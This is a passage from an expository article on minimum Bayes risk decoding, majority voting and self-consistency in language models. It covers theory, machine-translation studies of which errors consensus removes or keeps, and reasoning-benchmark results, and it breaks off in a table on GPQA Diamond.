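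Majority voting avoids the quadratic number of comparisons. With the same-year utility, the average of the pseudo-references is the share of votes for each answer: 0.55 for 1932, 0.25 for no year and 0.20 for 1923. Each candidate's expected utility is the vote share of its answer. Majority voting is therefore MBR decoding with averaged references, and in this case the averaging is exact.

### How the choice of utility gives MAP decoding and majority voting

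If u(y, h) is 1 when the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise, every term in the sum Σ p(y | x) · u(y, h) is zero except the one where y is h, so the sum equals p(h | x). The candidate with the highest expected utility is then the most probable string, and MBR decoding becomes MAP decoding. Eikema and Aziz describe this as a well-known result.

For majority voting, split each output into a chain of reasoning r and a final answer a. Let u be 1 if two outputs have the same final answer and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a candidate with final answer a is then

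Σ p(r, a | x), summed over all chains r, which equals p(a | x).

The candidate with the highest expected utility is one that ends in the most probable final answer, however the model reached it. Estimating p(a | x) as the share of samples that end in a means returning the most common answer, which is self-consistency. Bertsch and colleagues showed that self-consistency can also be derived by discarding the reasoning chains and applying exact match to the answers alone.

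Majority voting therefore still tries to find a mode, but it is the most probable final answer instead of the most probable string. This solves the problem of an answer's probability being split across many strings, but voting still tends to pick a wrong answer when that answer has the highest total probability.

The derivation also explains why weighting each vote by the probability of the whole output lowered accuracy in the original paper on self-consistency. Wang and colleagues tried this on grade-school math problems with Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, and accuracy fell from 74.4% for the plain vote to 59.9%. Samples already appear in proportion to their probability, so weighting them by probability counts it twice. An answer's expected total is then proportional to the sum of the *squared* probabilities of its chains, which favors answers with a few very probable chains,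 often short ones, over answers with many improbable ones. When Wang and colleagues adjusted the weights for length, the weights came out nearly equal, and accuracy was 74.1%, almost the same as for the plain vote.

A low sampling temperature can cause a similar problem. Suppose each of the five answers about the bridge were a single token, so that temperature acts on the whole answer. At a temperature of 0.2, "I do not know" would have a probability of about 0.50 and the three versions of 1932 would total only 0.33, so a majority vote would return the refusal. Lowering the temperature moves the vote toward MAP decoding, which can change the result when an answer has several wordings.

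Other methods differ from these mainly in what they count as agreement:

| Method | Utility |
|---|---|
| MAP decoding | 1 if the strings are identical |
| Self-consistency | 1 if the final answers are the same |
| Execution-based voting on computer code | 1 if the programs give the same results when run |
| MBR decoding in translation | a similarity score, such as BLEU or COMET |

Bertsch and colleagues describe the family of MBR methods by four choices: the candidates, the pseudo-references, the utility and the distribution to average over. For example, taking a vote among several models is MBR decoding with a mixture of their distributions. *Follow the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky, 2023) also presents majority voting as a case of MBR decoding, with the samples as a crowd that stands in for human writers. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) notes that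 the "consensus" scores developers report for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or DeepSeek's R1 also amount to MBR decoding with exact match as the utility.

Results for one method in this framework may not carry over to another. A translation utility gives partial credit for similar outputs, so a candidate can be selected without matching any other sample exactly. Self-consistency counts only exact matches, so two nearly identical wrong numbers don't add to each other's score. Whether voting raises accuracy depends on the model and the questions, so it can't be determined from the derivation.

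### Letting a model pick the consensus

Self-consistency needs final answers that a program can extract and compare. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) removed this requirement by having the model compare the responses itself. The method samples several responses, usually eight, and puts them all into one prompt with the instruction to "select the most consistent response based on majority consensus." The model replies with the number of the response it selects.

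Universal self-consistency performed about as well as ordinary voting on tasks where ordinary voting works. With Google's PaLM 2-L, it got 90.2% on grade-school math problems and 37.4% on competition problems, against 90.4% and 37.9% for ordinary voting. Universal self-consistency also works when no two responses match. When one question asked for a list of names and every response gave a different list, the model picked the response whose names appeared most often in the others, much as MBR decoding would with a utility based on overlap.

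Still, universal self-consistency isn't strictly MBR decoding. It has no explicit utility function and doesn't score pairs of outputs or average the scores. Nothing guarantees that the model's choice maximizes the expected value of any fixed utility. In MBR decoding, more samples give a better estimate of expected utility, but when Chen and colleagues went from 8 samples to 16, universal self-consistency became less accurate on the grade-school problems and agreed with the majority vote less often. They suggest that the model has trouble with long prompts and doesn't count perfectly.

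Universal self-consistency also returns only the index of the chosen response, with no score, whereas a majority vote comes with a vote share that one can try to use as a measure of confidence. The samples must all fit in the prompt, which limits their number. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) adds that the extra prompt makes the method slower, because the system can't reuse its earlier computation, and that a model acting as judge may be biased. Chen and colleagues tested for one such bias by shuffling the responses, and found that the order made little difference.

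Changing the instruction can change which response the method selects. Chen and colleagues got better summaries of government reports when they asked for the "most detailed" response instead of the most consistent one, with ROUGE-1 rising from 40.2 to 42.4. The rest of the procedure was identical, but detail has nothing to do with consensus. Because the model applies the prompt's standard in its own way, it is hard to verify that it is measuring agreement at all.

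### What the theory guarantees

The theory of MBR decoding covers both how averaging over samples reduces error and how far the result can fall short of the best possible output.

Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, address the first. Each pseudo-reference gives a candidate a score, and MBR decoding averages these scores to estimate the candidate's quality. Let q be the quality that people would assign, s the score from one pseudo-reference and m the average score. Then

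(q − m)² = average of (q − s)² − average of (m − s)².

Kamigaito and colleagues call the first term on the right bias and the second diversity. The error of the average is bias minus diversity, so for a given bias, the error is lower when the individual scores differ more.

In the bridge example with the same-year utility, the candidate "1932" scores 1 against 55% of outputs and 0 against the rest, so m is 0.55. If the bridge opened in 1932, then q is 1, the bias is 0.45 and the squared error is 0.2025. If it opened in 1923, then q is 0, the bias is 0.55 and the squared error is 0.3025. The diversity is 0.2475 in both cases because it depends only on how much the model's outputs vary, so we can't use it to tell which year is right.

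This also makes "more diversity" poor advice on its own. The formula is an identity that holds for any set of scores, including useless ones. Kamigaito and colleagues show that bias and diversity share a common term, so it is hard to raise one without raising the other. As bias approaches zero, so does diversity, because scores that are all correct can't differ.

In general, more samples don't guarantee a lower error. But if the samples are independent of each other once the correct output is fixed, each new sample either adds information about that output or leaves it unchanged, with diminishing returns. This fits the common finding that gains from sampling level off. The resulting upper limit on the error applies to the best possible use of the samples, which majority voting may not be.

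Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, take up the second matter. They assume a "human distribution" over outputs and define the best output as the one with the highest expected utility under it. *Regret* is how much of that expected utility one loses by returning the MBR output instead. With utilities between 0 and 1, n samples and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

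regret ≤ 3√(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d log d) + 2W.

The result requires a utility that represents each output as a list of d numbers and compares two outputs by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The same-year utility has this form, with one entry for each possible answer, but COMET doesn't. W is the Wasserstein distance between the human distribution and the model's, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Two outputs are far apart if the utility treats them very differently.

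The first two terms come from limited sampling and shrink as n grows. Once n is large, the first dominates, and halving it takes four times as many samples. This explains why early samples help more than later ones. The bound is a weak guarantee in practice, though. With δ = 0.05 and 768 numbers per output, a common size, the first two terms add up to about 26 for 100 samples and 2.7 for 1,000. Regret can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative in both cases. At 10,000 samples, the two terms add up to about 0.31. Ichihara and colleagues say they haven't proved that the bounds are tight, so actual regret may be much lower.

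They also derive an upper bound on regret for MAP decoding and find that, with enough samples, the bound for MBR decoding is smaller. This is only weak evidence that MBR decoding is better, because a smaller upper bound doesn't imply less regret. The bounds are also on different quantities, since regret is a loss of probability for MAP decoding and a loss of utility for MBR decoding.

The last term, 2W, doesn't depend on the number of samples. Suppose the bridge opened in 1923 and the human distribution gives that answer every time. The model puts only 0.20 on 1923, so 0.80 of its probability would have to move to match the human distribution. With the same-year utility, W is 0.80 and 2W is 1.6, which again exceeds the largest possible regret. The MBR output, 1932, has zero utility under the human distribution, so the actual regret is 1.

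Ichihara and colleagues also consider a simplified model that reproduces a random sample of human outputs. In this case, the last term shrinks as the training data grows, so with enough data and samples the MBR output approaches the best output under the human distribution. If the utility only approximates the one we care about, another error term remains no matter how much data there is.

An answer with zero regret can still be false, because regret is measured against what people would write. The bridge opened in 1923, but suppose 55% of the people who write about it give the date as 1932, and the model exactly matches the distribution of what they all write. W is then zero, and 1932 is the best output by the theory's definition. With enough samples, MBR decoding will return 1932 almost every time, with zero regret.

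## What did machine translation show about the errors that consensus removes and keeps?

Translation researchers have tested minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding on errors they can count, such as copied sentences and wrong numbers. Whether MBR removes an error depends mostly on how common the error is among the samples and how heavily the utility function penalizes it.

Eikema and Aziz tested MBR decoding on the German, Nepali and Sinhala models whose distributions they had measured. They drew 30 samples per sentence and used them as both candidates and pseudo-references. The utility was METEOR, a metric that matches the words of a translation to those of a reference.

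| METEOR score (average of both directions) | Single sample | Beam search | MBR decoding | Best of the 30, judged by the human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, training domain | 18.6 | 23.1 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| German, test domain | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, training domain | 29.5 | 32.6 | 34.0 | 39.1 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, test domain | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

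MBR decoding scored higher on average than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala, where the models had little training data, and lower for German. Its advantage on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets came entirely from translating out of English, where it gained 3.6 and 4.5 points, while it lost 0.6 and 0.7 points translating into English. The comparison somewhat favors MBR decoding because METEOR was used both to select the translations and to score them.

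### Why outliers lose

When all the samples for a sentence differ, a vote can't rank an empty string below the others. But Eikema and Aziz point out that the empty string is so unlike the other samples that its expected utility is very low.

Suppose 100 samples consist of one empty string and 99 different translations. Any two translations have a similarity of 0.4, and the empty string has a similarity of 0 to every translation. If we count each sample's perfect match with itself, the empty string scores 0.01 and each translation scores about 0.40.

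Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on copying. Translation datasets sometimes contain the same sentence on both sides, and a model trained on such pairs occasionally copies its input. Müller and Sennrich deliberately added copies to the training data. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, beam search copied the input in about half of its outputs. MBR decoding, with 100 samples and chrF, a utility that measures overlap in short character sequences, did so in less than 10%.

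So beam search made copying the model's most common behavior even though copies made up only a tenth of the training data, while MBR decoding did not amplify it. When copies made up between 5% and 25% of the training data, MBR decoding gave much better translations, by more than 10 BLEU points for Arabic–German. Müller and Sennrich acknowledge that the setting is artificial, because developers can easily filter copies out.

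This protection ends well before the bad outputs are a majority. Copies of one sentence match each other exactly, whereas good translations match each other only in part. Suppose 30 of the 100 samples are copies and 70 are translations. Any two translations have a similarity of 0.4, and a translation and a copy have a similarity of 0. A copy then scores 0.30, and a translation scores (1 + 69 × 0.4)/100, or about 0.29, so MBR decoding returns the copy.

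Müller and Sennrich also looked at hallucinations, which in translation are fluent text unrelated to the source. These are common when a model translates a kind of text it wasn't trained on. They trained a German–English model on medical text and tested it on IT manuals, the Koran, legal text and film subtitles. MBR decoding produced fewer hallucinations than beam search and scored better in two of the four new domains. On text like the training data, it came close to beam search but did not beat it.

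They counted a translation as a hallucination only if it shared almost no character sequences with the reference. That definition covers a sentence about the wrong subject, but not an otherwise good translation with a wrong date, which would closely resemble the other samples.

### Biases from the utility function

MBR decoding can also introduce errors that the samples don't have. Müller and Sennrich measured the length of German–French translations under several utilities. The human references averaged 20.2 tokens and random samples averaged 20.0, so the model got the length about right. The chosen translations averaged only 18.0 tokens when the utility was a version of chrF that emphasizes precision (the share of the candidate that also appears in the reference). They averaged 20.9 with a version that emphasizes recall (the share of the reference that the candidate covers).

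Both results make sense given how candidate translations are scored. Precision favors a short translation that leaves out anything doubtful, because it contains few words that could fail to match. Under recall, extra words barely lower the score and may match something. Müller and Sennrich tried to cancel the bias by scoring each pair in both directions and combining the results, but the translations were still shorter than the references.

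There was a similar problem with word frequency. Beam search overuses common words and underuses rare ones, and MBR decoding did the same to a lesser extent. A rare word appears in few samples, so a candidate containing it matches fewer of the others and scores lower. Random sampling reproduced word frequencies most faithfully but gave the worst translations.

I think this is the least welcome finding for anyone who wants to use consensus on facts.

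 The averaging that removes a rare mistake also works against a rare word that happens to be right, such as an uncommon name.

### Learned metrics and human ratings

METEOR, BLEU and chrF reward overlap in wording. Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET predict human ratings instead, so they can give a high score to a good translation that uses different words. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) drew 1,000 samples per sentence, used BLEURT as the utility, and had professional translators mark the errors in the results. A major error counted as 5 penalty points and most minor errors as 1.

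| English–German | Error points per sentence (lower is better) | Average log-probability under the model | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 0.39 | −38.0 | 31.5 | 75.6 |
| Beam search | 2.03 | −11.5 | 34.3 | 71.6 |
| MBR decoding with BLEU | 1.86 | −11.2 | 34.7 | 70.5 |
| MBR decoding with chrF | 2.14 | −13.2 | 34.2 | 71.4 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 1.66 | −24.4 | 25.4 | 79.0 |

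The human translations were by far the best, but the model assigned them by far the lowest probabilities. In one German sentence, an outbreak had come "mit Ansage", an idiom meaning that everyone could see it coming. Beam search translated the idiom literally as "with announcement", which had a log-probability of −2.8. A human translator wrote "predictably", which had a log-probability of −18.1.

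MBR decoding with BLEURT moved toward such less probable wordings, and its translations had significantly fewer error points than those from beam search. Major errors from terms that didn't suit the context fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions fell from 18 to 7. Raters also preferred MBR decoding for German–English, but the difference was not statistically significant.

However, the last column of the table shows that the MBR output scored higher than the human translation on BLEURT, even though raters found about four times as many error points in the MBR output. Part of the BLEURT gain therefore did not reflect better translation.

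When a weaker translation model produced poor samples, choosing among them by consensus made the translations worse according to human raters, even though the metric score rose. Freitag and colleagues repeated the test with a model about a quarter of the size. MBR decoding raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but the translators' average rating on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 to 3.55. With the larger model, the rating had risen from 4.47 to 4.67.

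Freitag and colleagues also tried scoring samples without comparing them to each other. A quality-estimation metric scores a translation against the source sentence alone, so it can rank 1,000 samples with 1,000 calls instead of a million. The two such metrics they tested picked translations that the raters scored at 4.05 and 3.44, below beam search, and some of these were unrelated to the source. They suggest that MBR decoding avoids this because a sample unlike all the others gets a low score. So comparing samples contributes to translation quality even when the utility is itself a good metric.

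### Wrong numbers and names

*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) used MBR decoding to look for kinds of error that COMET fails to detect. If a metric fails to detect some kind of error, choosing the best-scoring of 100 samples will tend to make that error show up in the output.

Amrhein and Sennrich found several cases in which MBR decoding with COMET chose a translation with a wrong number or name, although most of the samples had the right one. In one case, the German sentence said that a musician named Green left his band in 1970, but the chosen English translation, though fluent, gave the year as 1980.

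To see how common this was, they compared the numbers in each source sentence with those in the translation and checked the mismatches by hand. With BLEU or chrF++ (a variant of chrF) as the utility, about 4.5% of the numbers were wrong. The figure was 7.2% with COMET and 16.6% with a newer version of it. The pattern was similar for people's names. Beam search made fewer errors than MBR decoding on both numbers and names, whichever utility MBR used.

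They then measured how much COMET's score changes when a fact changes. They took a correct human translation, altered one detail, and scored both versions against the same 100 samples. Altering a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average and altering a name lowered it by 0.068, but a similar change to an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232. The scores of two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, about three times the drop from altering a number.

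This explains how 1980 can win. Suppose that 80 of 100 samples say 1970 and 20 say 1980, and that a mismatched year lowers a candidate's score against a sample by 0.04. A candidate with 1970 loses 0.04 against 20 of the samples, an average of 0.008 across all 100. A candidate with 1980 loses an average of 0.032. The four-to-one majority gives 1970 an advantage of only 0.024, which a candidate with 1980 can overcome if its wording is slightly closer to that of the other samples.

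When Amrhein and Sennrich replaced the samples with human translations, COMET's scores became more sensitive to every kind of change, but they were still far less sensitive to changes in numbers and names than in nouns. Low-quality samples therefore weren't the main cause of the number and name errors. The researchers also retrained COMET with about 61,000 added examples that had altered numbers and names and lowered scores. MBR decoding then made fewer of these errors, but still more than beam search.

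These experiments cover one family of metrics and one language pair, so other learned metrics may have different blind spots. This blind spot is especially serious for factual text, because a wrong year makes a sentence false however well it reads, but a general similarity measure gives the year little weight.

### When the metric improves and the translation doesn't

By 2024, language models had become good translators, and the case for MBR decoding with a single metric looked weaker. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 samples per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and tried many utility functions. Annotators marked errors, as professional evaluators do, in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, including English–German and English–Hausa.

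When MBR decoding used MetricX, a learned metric that estimates errors, as its utility, the average MetricX score fell to 0.66, from 1.58 for greedy decoding. By that measure, MBR decoding removed more than half of the errors. But human raters saw no general improvement over greedy decoding when the utility was MetricX or any other single metric, and in some language pairs the translations were significantly worse.

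Grading with a different metric did not solve the problem. Kovacs and colleagues found that learned metrics also overrated output chosen by one another, because these metrics tend to score the same translations highly. Earlier studies had often used a second metric as an independent check.

Single-metric decoding also changed the type of error. It generally made translations more fluent in languages with plenty of training data, but less accurate in most language pairs. On Chinese–English user reviews, for example, MetricX decoding cut fluency error points from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised accuracy error points from 1.23 to 2.36. In one case, a seller says that an order hasn't shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and another learned metric, XCOMET, both picked a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock, and XCOMET gave it a perfect score.

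Kovacs and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that MetricX compares a candidate only with the other samples, not with the source sentence, so a fluent mistake that many samples share will score well. The second is that modern language models make few fluency errors, so the few that MBR decoding fixes no longer make up for the accuracy it loses. Older translation systems made many more, which may be why Freitag and colleagues found a benefit in 2021.

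Combining metrics worked better. The best method ranked the 128 samples separately under several learned and word-overlap metrics, then returned the one with the best average rank. Raters found significantly fewer errors in its translations than in those from greedy decoding. In the seller example, two other metrics scored the out-of-stock translation low enough that the combined method did not choose it. This only works when the metrics miss different errors.

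In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with five utilities and three variants of MBR decoding. The metric used as the utility consistently improved more than the others. With COMET as the utility and 256 samples, COMET rose 8.0 points over a baseline without MBR decoding, while BLEU fell 0.5. But the other four metrics rose as well, so not all the gain was spurious. The study used only automatic metrics, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a human reader would notice.

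Their remedy treats the table of scores, with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference, as a noisy signal. It uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to rebuild the table from its few strongest patterns and drop the rest. This improved scores on other metrics when the utility was a learned metric, but worked less well for word-overlap metrics. The method can remove erratic scores, but a bias that affects the whole table in the same way is a strong pattern, so it would presumably survive.

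WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs shared tasks in which teams submit competing systems. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking may favor systems that use MBR decoding or quality-estimation reranking. The official ranking instead relies on professional annotators, who marked the errors in the submissions, according to Kocmi (2025) in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. WMT (2026) again specifies human evaluation for this year's task.

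Researchers still use MBR decoding to translate with language models. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) treat it as a way to use more computation on each answer, and ask which sentences benefit. They drew 1,024 samples per sentence from four models, including three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. For one model, about 60% of sentences had reached 95% of their possible gain by 128 samples, while others kept improving.

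Sentences gained most from consensus when the model was unsure of its next token, which fits the idea that consensus can change little when the samples already agree. However, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues used COMET both to choose the translations and to measure the gain, and they caution that the results may not fully carry over to other metrics. The link with uncertainty was weaker when they chose translations with one metric and graded them with another.

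### Compromises and one-way scores

*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) refines MBR decoding to address another fault, which is that it can choose a compromise between different kinds of answer. The paper gives the example of a customer with a faulty router. The prompt asks the model for either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Most samples follow this instruction, but one mixes a few steps with a line for an email. Standard MBR decoding returns the mixture because it partly resembles both kinds of answer.

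To measure this, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of responses in which each response belonged to a known group, such as lists, tables or single paragraphs. They checked whether the response that standard MBR decoding chose was also the best in its own group. The chosen response was the best in its group in only 36% of cases with one common utility and 48% with another.

They tested three fixes:

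- The cut-off method replaces any similarity below a threshold with a small constant, so that distant samples hardly affect the choice.
- Clustering sorts the samples into groups and applies MBR decoding within the largest group.
- The embedding method multiplies each similarity by a second score for how alike two responses are in form.

Clustering and embeddings raised the two percentages by roughly 28 to 39 points. The effect on quality was less consistent. On a set of single-turn instructions, the cut-off raised the share of responses that a judge model preferred to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%. On multi-turn conversations, it lowered the share from 71.3% to 70.0%. Clustering raised the shares by 3.7 and 1.2 points, respectively.

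Clustering makes MBR decoding more like majority voting, since the decoder selects the largest group and uses the utility only to choose which member to return. That would prevent a blend of two incompatible answers, but the output would still be wrong if the largest group is wrong.

The second fault is that standard MBR decoding scores each pair in only one direction. The noisy-channel method of Sakai and colleagues uses both directions. It turns the table of scores into four terms: how well the candidate matches given the reference, how well the reference matches given the candidate, an overall weight for the candidate, and an overall weight for the reference. The user can then adjust how much each term counts.

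The measured benefit is small so far. Using the best weights from one year's English–German test set raised the chrF score on the next year's set from 50.05 to 50.18. The best weights depended mainly on the metric and much less on whether the task was translation, summarization or image captioning, which may be the more useful result. A utility function that has a fault in one task is therefore likely to have it in others.

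### What carries over to factual answers

Consensus is good at removing outliers. If one sample out of a hundred gives a different answer and the other samples resemble each other, consensus will almost never return that answer, whether it is made up or correct.

Consensus keeps errors that most samples share and errors that the utility function doesn't detect. Majority voting on short answers largely avoids the second problem because it compares the answers themselves. If 80 samples give the correct year, 1970, and 20 give 1980, voting returns 1970, while consensus decoding with COMET might not. But if 80 samples give 1980, a utility function that is more sensitive to years only makes the wrong answer more certain to be selected.

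## When does majority voting help on reasoning problems, and when does it hurt?

With enough samples, a majority vote returns the model's most common answer to a question, so it is right only when that answer is correct. To compare the most common answer, which has probability p, with a rival that has a smaller probability q, we can score each sample +1 for the common answer, −1 for the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected score per sample is p − q, which is positive. By the law of large numbers, the average score approaches p − q as the number of samples grows, so the chance that the rival gets at least as many votes shrinks toward zero. The same is true of every other rival, so if there are finitely many possible answers, the chance that any rival wins also shrinks to zero.

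With two possible answers, the vote's chance of being right changes as follows:

| Samples | Right answer has probability 0.6 | Right answer has probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, describes when majority voting helps. If independent jurors are each right with a probability above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, but if the probability is below one half, a single juror is more likely to be right than a larger jury. Repeated samples from a model are independent, but under the theorem voting helps only on questions where each sample has a better than one-half chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time on a whole test may be right 5% of the time on some of its questions.

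With more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote with less than half of the probability. Suppose it has probability 0.4 and two wrong answers have 0.3 each. If ties break at random, a vote over five samples is right about 45% of the time and a vote over a hundred is right roughly 80% of the time, with accuracy approaching 100% as more samples are added. If a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.6 instead, accuracy approaches zero. A single sample is right 40% of the time in both cases. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that old test logs that mark each response only as right or wrong are therefore not enough to determine how accurate a vote over those responses would have been.

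How fast the vote settles depends on the lead. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a bound for questions where the right answer is the most common one. With m possible answers, n votes and a lead of Δ over the strongest wrong answer,

chance of a wrong vote ≤ (m − 1) · e^(−nΔ²/2).

The bound is loose. For 101 votes between two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, it gives 0.13, while the true figure is 0.02. But it correctly implies that halving the lead requires about four times as many votes for the same reliability.

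### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on four language models of the time. They drew 40 samples per question and averaged the results over 10 runs. The baseline was a single chain of reasoning from greedy decoding. Some of the results, in percent correct:

| Test | UL2, 20 billion parameters | LaMDA, 137 billion | PaLM, 540 billion | GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
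| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 4.1 → 7.3 | 17.1 → 27.7 | 56.5 → 74.4 | 60.1 → 78.0 |
| Algebra, multiple choice (AQuA) | 23.6 → 26.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 39.8 → 52.0 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 51.4 → 55.7 | 57.9 → 63.1 | 79.0 → 80.7 | 79.0 → 81.5 |
| Multi-step yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | 53.3 → 54.9 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 73.4 → 79.8 |

One of the math problems describes a 60-mile bike trip with a stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Majority voting corrected this error. Two of the samples reached the correct answer of 25 by different methods, one subtracting both distances from 60 and the other locating the second stop at mile 45.

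How much majority voting helps depends partly on the baseline. Condorcet's argument compares many votes with one random vote, but greedy decoding is usually better than a random sample. In a smaller test of UL2 on the algebra questions, a single random sample scored 19.7%, greedy decoding 23.6% and a ten-sample vote 25.3%. The vote gained 5.6 points over one sample but only 1.7 over greedy decoding.

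Voting also can't produce an answer that the model never gives. On a task of joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored 0% both with greedy decoding and with 40 votes. Wang and colleagues suggested starting with 5 or 10 samples, which gave most of the gain in most cases.

### Why average accuracy can rise, flatten or fall

Voting helps on some questions in a benchmark and hurts on others. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right. The gain over a single sample therefore approaches this share minus the average single-sample accuracy, and it can be negative.

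Accuracy may not move steadily toward that limit. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that GPT-3.5's voted accuracy often rose at first and then fell as they added votes. Their explanation is that easy questions settle quickly, while hard ones get worse slowly. Suppose that half of the questions have a 0.85 chance of a right answer, the other half have a 0.4 chance, and each has two possible answers:

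| Votes | Easy half | Hard half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.646 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.645 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.630 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.577 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

Accuracy can also fall first and then rise. With chances of 0.65 and 0.1, average accuracy dips from 0.375 to 0.373 at three votes and then climbs to 0.5, because the hard questions settle first. If nearly all questions have one answer that is clearly the most likely, accuracy levels off after a few votes.

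For a test with these two kinds of question, Chen and colleagues derive the best number of votes. Let α be the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ the chances of a right answer on easy and hard ones. When the curve rises and then falls, the peak is near

K* = 2 · log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

For the table above this gives 3.96, and the nearest odd number is indeed 3. Real tests have a range of difficulties, so Chen and colleagues fit a more flexible curve to a small set of questions with known answers. On 500 fact-checking questions, the fitted curve closely matched the measured accuracy for up to 1,000 votes. On one of those questions, the model gave the right answer with probability 0.34 and one wrong answer with probability 0.56, so more votes could only lower the chance of getting it right.

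### Choosing the number of samples

Most recent work on sample budgets tries to find the model's most common answer with as few samples as possible. Easy questions need few votes, so a system can stop sampling early on them and draw more samples when the vote is close.

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, do this by computing after each sample how strongly the votes so far suggest that the leading answer would still be the most common with unlimited samples. Sampling stops once this support passes a threshold, or after 100 samples. They tested the rule with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. An average of 3 samples per question matched the accuracy of a fixed 10, and an average of about 10 matched that of a fixed 100. Computation fell by less than the number of samples did, because questions on which sampling stops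 early also tend to have shorter answers.

Other rules, such as the one in *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026), guarantee a limit on the risk of wrongly certifying an answer as the most common. The rule works like a series of bets on a target answer chosen in advance. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 + λ for each vote for the target and by 1 − λ for each vote for the runner-up. If the target isn't more common than the runner-up, the stake is unlikely ever to grow large. To keep the risk of a false certificate below 5%, the stake has to reach 60. With λ = 0.5, a score of 24 votes to 8 multiplies the stake by 66, which is enough, but 24 to 12 multiplies it only by about 4. The full rule mixes several bet sizes and also checks that no answer it hasn't seen yet could be more common than the target. The number of samples it needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the target's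 lead.

This explains why advice about how many samples to draw differs so much. Bay and Yearick write that the vote settles within a few dozen draws. That is reasonable for questions with a clear leader, but when the lead is only a few percentage points, the vote needs hundreds or thousands of draws to settle.

*BARS* (2026) adds the option of refusing to answer when the budget is too small to settle the vote. *PETS* (2026) divides a fixed total budget among many questions so that as many as possible get the answer that infinitely many votes would give. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) warns that samples that continue from the same opening reasoning are correlated, so a certificate based on them may hold only for that opening, not for the model's answers to the question in general.

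Ota and colleagues state that certifying an answer as the most common does not certify it as correct. This matters in their example of a hospital that uses a model to decide how urgently emergency patients need a doctor. If the model usually underrates the urgency of a certain kind of case, the rule will certify the wrong urgency with a 5% risk of error, where "error" means only that some other answer is at least as common. Allowing more samples makes the outcome worse on such questions.

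### When most questions lose and the average gains

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often majority voting lowers accuracy on the 198 four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond. The study used two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 and counted voting as "backfiring" on a question if a 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than one sample. Bahuguna developed hypotheses from 47 of the questions and registered them before analyzing the other 151, where all the hypotheses held.

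| All 198 questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 0.342 | 0.273 |
| Average accuracy, 64 votes | 0.369 | 0.313 |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
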